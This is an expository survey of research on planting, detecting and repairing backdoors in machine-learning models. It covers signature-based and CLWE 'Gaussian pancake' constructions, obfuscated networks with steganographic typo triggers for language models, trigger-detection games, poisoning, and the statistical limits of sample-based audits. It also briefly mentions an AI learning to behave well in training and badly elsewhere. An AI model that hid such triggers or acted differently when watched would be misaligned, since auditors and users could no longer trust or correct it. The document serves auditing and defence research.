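An honest training procedure, called Train, takes data and random numbers and produces a model h. A dishonest one, called Backdoor, produces a model h\* and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can turn almost any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

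h\*(x′) = −h\*(x)

The model outputs +1 or −1, which for a bank's loan model could mean approval or rejection. This key works on practically every loan application and changes only a few of its details, whereas the model with the 128-bit trigger reacts to a single string.

Suppose an auditor receives a model and does not know which procedure produced it. Let A be an efficient test that outputs 1 if it judges the model to have a backdoor. The advantage of the test is

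|Pr[A(h\*) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n is the security parameter that sets the length of the keys. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the model, while white-box undetectability covers tests that receive its complete description, including the architecture and all the weights.

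An undetectable backdoor cannot make the model noticeably less accurate, because an auditor could then detect it by measuring accuracy. The definition compares backdoored models with those produced by a particular honest procedure, so a backdoor is undetectable only relative to that procedure. If the procedure is unusual, the result may have little bearing on ordinary models.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing examples of its use gives nobody a noticeably better chance of producing a new example. Otherwise, a customer who buys altered loan applications from the bank's dishonest contractor might compare a few of them with the originals, work out the trick and resell it. The definition compares people who have examples with people who don't, because requiring that nobody could ever find a change that works might be impossible to satisfy. Many models without backdoors also change their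 answers after small, well-chosen changes to the input.

### Backdoors that need a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures for the query-access case. A signer uses a secret signing key to turn a message into a signature, a string valid only for that message, and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the signing key, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

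The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and another part, such as the least important digits, as a possible signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. The backdoored model will almost certainly answer all the auditor's queries as the original would, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The method works for every training procedure. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a signature bought for one loan application is useless for another.

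The model contains only the verification key. Reading the weights may therefore reveal the check but not an input that passes it, as with a trigger stored as a hash. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and do not try to hide the check in their main construction. They also describe a version that fits in a four-layer network and looks more like a naturally trained one, but they cannot prove that it is white-box undetectable.

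### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

The white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The model has one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Here gᵢ·x means multiplying each number in the input x by the matching number in gᵢ and adding the results. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ at random between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the output weights wᵢ.

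The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm but controls the random numbers. They pick a secret vector s and draw vectors gᵢ that look Gaussian, but for which gᵢ·s is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81, and if it is 3.6, the cosine is about −0.81. The weighted sum of the cosines therefore changes sign too, whatever output weights the training produced, except for inputs very close to the boundary between the two answers.

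The file contains no trigger and no instruction that checks for one. An auditor who knew s could confirm the pattern immediately by multiplying s with each gᵢ. Without s, they have to find a direction along which the vectors bunch together. Viewed in a plane containing the secret direction, the vectors form parallel stripes, whereas ordinary Gaussian vectors form a round cloud. Cryptographers therefore call the altered distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In hundreds of dimensions, there are too many directions to try, and the altered vectors also look like a round cloud from almost all of them.

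The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE, is hard. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either z is random and has nothing to do with y, or

z = γ(y·u) + a small error, without the whole-number part

where u is a secret direction and γ a scaling factor. The solver has to say which. The assumption is that no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a 2021 proof by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang that an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on the difficulty of such lattice problems. Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to one half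 gives the pancakes, and telling these from ordinary Gaussian vectors is just as hard.

A detector for the backdoor could also determine whether a batch of vectors is ordinary or pancakes. Someone with such a batch can use it as the hidden layer of a model, train the output weights on any data, and run the detector on the finished model. The model is clean if the vectors are ordinary and backdoored if they are pancakes, so the detector's result identifies the batch. If no efficient method can tell the two kinds of vectors apart, no efficient detector exists. This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the auditor receives the training data and the random numbers along with the weights.

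This is a computational limit, since an auditor with unlimited time could search through the possible directions. The backdoor is also easy to replicate, because anyone who sees an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get s, which works on every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. An honest trainer gives the neurons random Gaussian weights, averages their outputs and compares the average with a threshold. A dishonest trainer draws weights that vary slightly more along a secret direction, which involves only a few of the input's numbers. Moving an input in that direction makes the neurons respond more strongly and raises the average above the threshold. The backdoor can therefore turn rejections into approvals but not the reverse. Detecting the direction is a form of the sparse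 PCA problem. Its hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture, the claim that no efficient method can tell a random network of acquaintances from one with a modest planted group of people who all know each other.

### An implementation for random Fourier features

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the CLWE backdoor with standard scientific software. Their main model had 64 input numbers, 1,200 cosine features and a key that changed ten of those numbers. It was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, and a clean model was right on 68.4%. In their first version, adding the key reversed 86.9% of the answers. After they made the vectors concentrate more tightly around half-integers, the key reversed at least 99.8%.

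They then ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs. None showed a significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. They repeated one test of each kind in ten configurations, with keys that changed between 8% and 50% of the inputs, and again found no significant difference.

These tests provide much weaker evidence than the theorem, which covers every efficient test. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models to rule out that the output tests were too weak to find anything, and again found no difference. That result indicates that the tests don't raise many false alarms, but not that they would catch a detectable backdoor. Collins and colleagues would have had to run them on a model with a cruder backdoor to check that.

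The implementation also leaves the hardness of CLWE unproved. Collins and colleagues point out that the hardness results describe what happens as the number of inputs grows, and that they have no evidence that 64 or 128 inputs are enough to make the problem hard. Small instances of a hard problem can be easy, as with factoring 15. They also didn't try a detector that chooses its queries based on earlier answers, or test whether the backdoor survives further training.

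They also found that a random fake key reversed about 49% of the answers, which raises doubts about how useful the real key is. Someone without it who tried random changes would need only about two attempts per input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, similarly criticize the original construction, noting that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person who has it. Such an attack must work about equally well on clean models, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. An auditor can therefore use it to show that a model is fragile, but not that anyone tampered with it.

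### Flaws that clean models share

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor with a much more useful key, which lets its holder make two quite different inputs produce almost the same output. This could cause a false match in a system that compares images. The result applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the n input numbers by a random Gaussian matrix to produce m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and training must leave this layer unchanged. In the remaining layers, small changes in the input must produce small changes in the output, and large changes must produce large ones. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

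The trainer alters only the random numbers in the first layer and receives a key z such that the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, for every input x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m.

Even a test with unlimited computing power can barely tell the backdoored models from clean ones. If the first layer reduces n inputs to m numbers, the test's advantage is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces 10,000 pixels to 100 numbers, this is 0.1, which would allow a test to be right 55% of the time when half the models have backdoors. That is too little to support an accusation, though it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

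An auditor with unlimited time could find z by trying every possibility, but they would find similar vectors in a clean model too. A layer that compresses so many possible images into so few numbers is bound to give some of them nearly the same output. Both models therefore have the same kind of flaw, but somebody knows how to exploit it in the backdoored one. The weights contain almost no evidence of what the trainer knows, so this limit is information-theoretic rather than computational. However, anyone who obtains the key can prove with two queries that it works, by comparing the outputs for z and for an input of all zeros.

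### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers many more kinds of model, but it assumes that honest developers also obfuscate, or scramble, their models before releasing them. Barak and colleagues proved that perfect obfuscation is impossible, so the paper uses a weaker kind called indistinguishability obfuscation. With this kind, if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

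They prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor in any neural network that goes through this process. The only other condition is a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. The trainer can make the input changes that activate the backdoor arbitrarily small.

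The proof resembles the earlier example of a model that stores a 256-bit number, which might or might not be the hash of a trigger. Here, a pseudorandom generator expands a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Suppose the trainer adds a check that succeeds only for a seed that expands to a stored string. If the stored string is truly random, almost certainly no seed expands to it. The check then never succeeds, so the program computes the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. If the trainer instead stores a string generated from a seed they know, the check succeeds for that seed, but no efficient test can tell the string from a random one. The obfuscated program with a working backdoor is therefore indistinguishable from the honest obfuscated program. The trainer makes the backdoor non-replicable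 by also requiring a digital signature.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why they couldn't just hide a hard logic puzzle and use its solution as the key. Such puzzles are hard in the sense that no known efficient method solves all of them. A backdoor needs puzzles that are hard when generated at random, which is a stronger requirement.

For language models, the trigger has to fit into ordinary text. The theorem therefore also assumes a steganographic function, which can hide a string of bits in a prompt and recover it. Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate this with deliberate typos, where a misspelled word stands for 1 and a correct one for 0. The model behaves like a malicious model of the trainer's choice when a prompt contains the right hidden string, and like the honest model otherwise. This construction would hide the nerve-agent backdoor from an auditor who holds the weights. The language-model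 version is replicable, so anyone who learns the hidden string can reuse it.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls indistinguishability obfuscation impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. An auditor could probably see that such a model is obfuscated, but couldn't tell whether it also has a backdoor.

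### What an auditor can conclude

These theorems show that access to the weights is not always enough for a guarantee. For random Fourier features and obfuscated networks, under the stated assumptions, an efficient verification tool that reads the weights and never approves a backdoored model can have only a negligible chance of approving a clean model from the same training procedure. Otherwise, its approvals would distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. The verification tools in the previous section never approve a bad network but often fail to reach a verdict, and better engineering cannot remove that weakness for these types of model.

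Weight access is still useful for finding cruder backdoors. In a hypothetical example, an auditor puts the chance of a crude backdoor at 1% and the chance of an undetectable one at 1%. An inspection of the weights catches 90% of crude backdoors and raises no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 2% to about 1.1%. Better inspection could bring it close to 1%, but no lower. Whether the inspection is worthwhile depends on how likely crude backdoors are, which the theorems don't establish. The theorems also don't cover accidental faults, such as ordinary jailbreaks, for which auditors may find gradients and activations very useful.

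The signature construction is a reason to give auditors the weights. If one-way functions exist, an auditor with only query access cannot detect this backdoor in any type of model, while an auditor with the weights might notice the signature check.

The theorems also do not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. In the looser version that Collins and colleagues tested, about one in five ordinary Gaussian vectors would fit a given secret key. The probability that 1,200 of them all fit by chance is about 10⁻⁸³⁹, and there are far too few possible keys to make such a match likely for any of them. The flaws that Bogdanov and colleagues exploit do occur in honestly trained networks of the type they study, but the honest trainer has no key to them.

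The constructions also don't cover large language models trained in the usual way. In the random-feature models, an auditor knows exactly how clean hidden weights should be distributed, and the proof shows that the altered ones look the same. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that nobody knows a formula for how the weights of a conventionally pre-trained model should be distributed. The 2022 proofs therefore don't carry over, but the lack of a formula also makes it hard for an auditor to say that a weight looks wrong.

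Two papers on image classifiers make it less safe to assume that white-box undetectability will remain confined to simple networks, though they don't prove anything about chatbots. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a construction based on sparse PCA for backdooring pre-trained classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports experiments in which a backdoor in modern classifiers withstood several defences applied after training.

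### Checking how the model was made

An auditor who cannot tell from the weights whether a model has a backdoor can look for evidence about how the model was trained. The random-feature backdoors depend entirely on the choice of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove that it sampled them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Asking the trainer to disclose the numbers isn't enough, because altered numbers also look random.

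This would be easy for the main model that Collins and colleagues built. An auditor who had supplied the seed for the random numbers could regenerate the 76,800 numbers in the vectors gᵢ and compare them with the file. The same check would detect the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which also needs altered random numbers in a layer that training leaves unchanged. The check would not rule out tampering elsewhere in the model.

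Training a language model changes all its weights, so the auditor would have to verify the whole training run. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation was carried out correctly, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the computation itself. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this approach only suits customers who specify the training algorithm and pay someone else to run it, and that it is much harder when the trainer also provides the expertise. Developers of general-purpose models choose their own data, architecture and training methods, so an auditor could verify that a developer followed its procedure without learning whether that procedure was designed to insert a backdoor.

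Retraining a model might disrupt a backdoor that no one has detected, but not reliably. Training examples will almost never contain a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the signature backdoor, gradient descent should leave the part that checks for one unchanged. With random Fourier features, retraining only the output weights leaves the backdoor intact, because the key reverses the sign of every cosine whatever those weights are. Retraining the hidden layer might break the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could make it survive.

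Any network can provably be made to resist gradient descent, at least if its neurons output only 0 or 1. The new network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so all the gradients are zero and further training changes nothing. However, an auditor with the weights would easily notice three identical copies, and anyone who tried to fine-tune the model would see that it had no effect. Training a new model from scratch with trusted data, code and random numbers would avoid the original trainer's backdoor, but it means paying for the training again.

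Auditors could also refuse obfuscated models. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues would then not apply, because it only shows that a backdoored model looks like an obfuscated model without a backdoor. They argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But a company can also protect these by giving auditors de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights on its servers. Refusing obfuscated models would burden developers little for now, since indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical.

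Such a rule would be harder to enforce against less formal kinds of obfuscation, because large networks are hard to understand and an auditor may not be able to tell deliberate scrambling from the ordinary results of training. It would also not help against backdoors in random features, since models with those backdoors have exactly the same form as clean ones.

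## Recognising a trigger when it arrives and repairing a model without finding the backdoor

An auditor judging a model as a whole can't rule out an undetectable backdoor, but some audits could require less. A bank that can't tell whether its loan model has a backdoor might still be able to tell whether a particular application triggers one. It might also be able to replace the model's answer with one that the dishonest contractor could not have influenced.

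### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano and colleagues study the recognition of triggers as a game. For the loan model, it has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of applications and an original model f from a known family of models.
2. A random draw from D picks one application, x\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored model f\* from the same family. It must give the opposite answer to f on x\*, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of D.
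4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary application from D, or f\* with x\*. The defender has to work out which.

The defender has the model's full description and can draw more applications from D. The attacker knows the defender's method. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

Because the attacker must commit to f before x\* is drawn at random, they can't make the two cases look identical. Suppose each model in a family approves exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible applications. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, they could pick the model that approves only x\*, then let f\* be a model that approves some other application at random. The attacker would then be removing an exception at x\*, and in both cases the defender would see a model that approves one random application, along with a different application that it rejects.

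Because the trigger is drawn from D, it also resembles ordinary applications. The theorems therefore don't cover a trigger that D would practically never produce, such as a customer's question with a secret 128-bit string pasted into it.

### Predicting the original answer

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the family of models is. A family shatters a set of inputs if its models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers on that set. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Rules that approve everyone above some income have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer. Linear rules based on 99 yes-or-no questions have VC dimension 100.

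For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof gives a defence that wins with probability at least 1 − 15·VC·ε, and an attack that holds every defender to 1 − ½(VC − 1)ε, or to one half if that is larger. The attack uses a shattered set and reverses the answer only at x\*. Since every pattern of answers on the set is possible, the answers to the other inputs give no hint that this one is wrong.

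The defender tries to predict the original model's answer to an application. If the prediction differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender concludes that the application is the trigger. To make the prediction, the defender draws applications from D, labels them by running the suspect model, and applies a learning method to the labelled applications.

The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it is likely to avoid the inputs the attacker changed. For the linear rules with 99 questions and ε = 10⁻⁶, the proof uses samples of 200,000 applications. Such a sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong with probability at most 0.05%. To outvote the samples that do contain altered answers, the defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With enough votes, the defender wins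 at least 99.8% of the time.

This defence doesn't use the weights, so anyone who can query the model and draw applications from D could use it. The attack works even against defenders who hold the full description, so access to the weights can improve this guarantee by at most a constant factor for defenders with unlimited time.

In principle, such a defender can handle large models. About ten trillion random examples are enough to approximate a model with 10⁹ parameters, and they will almost certainly miss a backdoor that reverses the answer to just one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely inputs. The obstacle is computing the prediction, which takes exponential time with the method in the proof.

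Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that picks a random model close to the suspect one and checks whether the two agree on the input. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, by a logarithmic factor, but it needs only one random model. They suggest approximating the defence by making small random changes to the suspect model's weights, which would require white-box access.

### Defenders with limited time

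A family is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples from any distribution and, with high probability, produce a model that is wrong on only a small fraction of that distribution. Such an algorithm can replace the slow prediction method, so every efficiently learnable family is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough.

The converse is false, at least in a setting where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues take 2ⁿ random functions from this table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close to f.

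In another version, each model may have one exceptional input, which its file lists openly. The attacker can make x\* the exception, and the defender can win by checking whether the file lists the input they received. An efficient defender with only query access could not recognise x\*, because a random function's other values give no usable clue to its value at x\*. Christiano and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived".

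If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then for the family of all polynomial-size circuits, having the circuit's description doesn't help an efficient defender. The attacker starts with a function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without its key, and obfuscates it to make f. Once they know x\*, they "puncture" the key, making a reduced key that gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at x\*. They then build the backdoored circuit f\* from the punctured key and the wrong answer for x\*, and obfuscate it too.

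The defender fails because f and f\* are each indistinguishable from a hypothetical third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for x\*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It is also indistinguishable from f\*, because someone who has only the punctured key cannot tell the right answer from a random bit. An efficient defender can therefore do hardly better than guess at random. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, since ε is only 2⁻ⁿ, so the limit is purely computational.

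This doesn't settle whether an efficient defence exists for less powerful families. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open for circuits of logarithmic depth, which can't be learned efficiently if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

### Reading a decision tree

For decision trees, they found a defence that uses the model's structure. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender runs the tree once on the suspect input, counts the different tests it applies, and flags the input if there are too many.

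Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf reached after 17 different questions receives one input in 131,072. A tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs to the original tree pass through 17 questions.

The trigger has to pass through many questions in at least one of the two trees. Suppose x\* passes through a questions in the original tree and b in the backdoored tree. All inputs that match x\* on these questions get opposite answers from the two trees, and they make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees differ on fewer than one input in ten billion, a + b must be at least 34. Since a is almost always 16 or less, the backdoored tree almost always needs at least 18 questions to single out so few inputs.

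A defender who can see the tree's questions, which play the role of weights here, can run the defence in about the time it takes to evaluate the tree once. A defender with query access could also recognise the trigger, because efficient algorithms can learn such trees from well-chosen queries when all inputs are equally likely. Learning the tree takes many evaluations, so seeing the questions saves time but isn't required.

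Extending this idea to other models is difficult. Looking for parts of a circuit that receive an unusual combination of signals when the trigger arrives does not always work. Christiano and colleagues report a counterexample by Thomas Read, in which f outputs 1 when the last two of n bits are both 1, and f\* also outputs 1 on the single input where every bit except the last is 1. Read wrote f\* as a formula in which every gate receives each combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs, so no gate receives a rare combination at the trigger. Simplifying the formula exposes the exception, but nobody has a general way to do this for a trained network.

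Christiano and colleagues want such defences because they worry that an AI system could learn on its own to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In that case the trigger isn't chosen at random, so their guarantees don't apply. A defence that retrains a model on the system's outputs might also reproduce the fault, since similar training produced it. They point out that a defender who can inspect the whole training process may have an advantage, just as the original key would expose the trigger in the circuit example. That is a reason to give auditors outside-the-box access as well as the weights.

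### Repair through random queries

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes the bank's other option, repairing a model's answers without trying to detect anything. It builds on a 1980s idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and somebody needs 57 + 68. They pick a random number, say 41, and ask the program for 57 + 41 and 68 − 41, which should give 98 and 27. They then ask it to add those two results, which should give 25.

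The program has to be right three times, which happens about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Someone who rigged the program to get 57 + 68 wrong would gain nothing, since the user almost never asks it that question.

In this setting the attacker may choose the input x\*, but not the distribution or the correct answers. This fits the bank's case, because its dishonest contractor can choose which customers to favour but cannot change who repays their loans. The guarantee requires an assumption about the correct answers, but not about how the contractor built the model. The bank also has to know that the model is accurate on average, which it can check with a random sample.

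A repaired answer counts as secure if it is essentially the same as the answer from a clean model chosen independently of the contractor's model. It doesn't have to be correct for every customer.

The simplest case is a score that is close to a linear function of n numbers, with inputs spread uniformly over a convex region such as a ball. To repair the score at x\*, the user picks two random points on a line through x\*, queries the model at both, and extends the straight line through the two scores to x\*. They repeat this and take the median. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed, so an attacker who has corrupted the model around x\* rarely affects the scores the user queries. The user needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

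The repair magnifies the model's ordinary errors. In a ball with 100 dimensions and radius 1, half of all points lie more than 0.993 from the centre. If x\* is the centre, the two random points might be at distances 0.985 and 0.995, and an error of 0.001 in one score can shift the repaired score by about 0.1. To guarantee that a repaired score is within one point of the clean one, the original model must be within 1/2,000 of a point on almost all inputs. The attacker can still choose the repaired score within that one-point margin. If the noise in the true scores is harmless, a refined version of the repair uses labelled data to remove any systematic bias and magnifies errors somewhat less.

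The same method works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on the line, but it can magnify errors by a factor of around (nd²)ᵈ. For n = 100 and d = 2, that is 160,000, ignoring constants. Rapid growth with the degree is unavoidable. One polynomial of degree 4 equals 1 at the centre of the 100-dimensional ball but is below 0.0002 at half of all points, so it is hard to distinguish from zero using random queries.

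For yes-or-no models, Goldwasser and colleagues give a method for producing an entire clean model. It requires the correct answers to be close to a weighted sum of parities with no small nonzero weights. A parity records whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are set. Shallow decision trees meet this condition. The user finds the important parities by querying the suspect model, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the contractor cannot influence the result.

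The theorem's requirement that the supplied model be "sufficiently accurate" is demanding. For trees that use up to seven of 128 possible questions per input, the model must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million. If the model meets this condition, repair takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone.

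All these methods use only queries and, in some cases, labelled data. The earlier approach of randomised smoothing also uses queries but sends them close to x\*, so it fails if the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood of x\*. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether reading the weights would allow better repairs. They also explain that no query-based method can cover every distribution and still use fewer resources than retraining, because without knowledge of the distribution, queries are no more useful for learning than random labelled examples.

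Unlike the inputs in these cases, a language model's prompts are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that good replies follow a low-degree polynomial or a short list of parities. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that finds suitable random questions automatically, but its machine-learning examples are components such as the sigmoid, a function of one number. One can recover the sigmoid at x from its values at x + r and r, because eˣ = eˣ⁺ʳ/eʳ. No comparable identity is known for a whole language model.

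### Backdoors planted through training data

Work on large models has to rely on other restrictions. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach the model to recognise triggers from a given number of examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run that procedure to obtain a detector. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The argument does not cover the constructions of Christiano and colleagues or the 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, in which the attacker chooses the function, the weights or the random numbers directly.

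Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger rule that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when finding the key meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

The defender's examples must include triggers, and a secret trigger may never turn up in ordinary data. Kaneko treats finding triggers as a separate problem and suggests red teaming or investigating past incidents. The proof for hidden keys doesn't use the suspect model's weights, because the defender trains a new model. It also assumes that the defender can recognise the bad output, which in the experiments was a fixed phrase. A defender who knows the phrase could run the suspect model on a new input and check whether the phrase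 appears, without reconstructing the rule.

Many other defences are supported only by tests, which are often easy. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that most evaluations use simple triggers such as a visible patch on an image. Success on those tests is weak evidence that a defence would work against an attacker who has tried to make the trigger hard to recognise.

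## The reply that an audit need only cover inputs users will send

Every backdoor described so far depends on inputs that ordinary users would almost never send, so an auditor might reasonably ignore such inputs. Even a terrible reply harms no one if nobody sends the prompt that produces it. On this view, the auditor can test a random sample of the requests the model will receive, rather than trying to cover the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts.

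Let D be the deployment distribution, and let h(x) be the harm that the model's reply to input x would cause. The average harm per request is

Σ D(x)·h(x)

added up over all inputs. An input that never occurs has D(x) = 0 and drops out, however bad the reply. A random sample from D estimates the rest, however many inputs are possible. O'Neil's audits, which use all the historical data she can get, have such a sample from the start.

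The reply assumes that the auditor can sample the inputs users will send, that the distribution of those inputs will stay the same after the audit, and that nobody will choose inputs to make the model fail. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that average harm is what matters.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of requests, and the auditor tests N random requests without seeing a failure. With 95% confidence, the auditor can reject any value of p for which the probability of such a clean sample, (1 − p)ᴺ, is less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

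(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so pN is about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and say it applies to samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate of 3%.

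A language model that produces 100,000 clean samples could still have a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. If it handles a billion requests a day, that is 30,000 failures a day. To exclude an average of more than one failure a day, the auditor needs about three billion clean samples, three times the daily traffic. The same ratio holds for any period and any volume of use, so excluding more than one expected failure a year would take about 1.1 trillion clean samples for this model.

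### Testing on an operational profile

Software engineers tested programs this way long before anyone audited chatbots. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. In practice, it lists operations and their probabilities. Musa (1999) gives the example of a system that processes phone calls, in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. Testers who draw their test cases in these proportions can estimate how often the system will fail for its users.

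Two papers from 1993 explain why this method cannot establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Such a system fails about once every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, and Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

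Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask how confident an observer should be after seeing a program run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure must first watch the program run for a billion hours without one. By the same formula, a model that has passed 100,000 tests has about a one in 10,000 chance of handling its next billion requests without a failure.

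The observer may have other reasons to trust the program, such as a good record for similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who wants to establish a median time to failure of a million hours, and will test for only 1,000, must almost believe that figure before testing begins. They also conclude that combining the test results with mathematical proofs and careful development methods would still not provide enough evidence.

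Time is less of an obstacle in testing a chatbot than an aircraft, because thousands of copies can answer test requests at once. But running three billion tests in three days would take as much computing capacity as serving all the model's users. The difficulty of testing therefore depends on how low the failure rate must be. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

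### Getting a sample of real use

Users have not yet sent requests to an unreleased model, so the auditor needs a substitute for D. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used conversations with earlier OpenAI models. They picked a random user message from recent traffic, kept the conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. Across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

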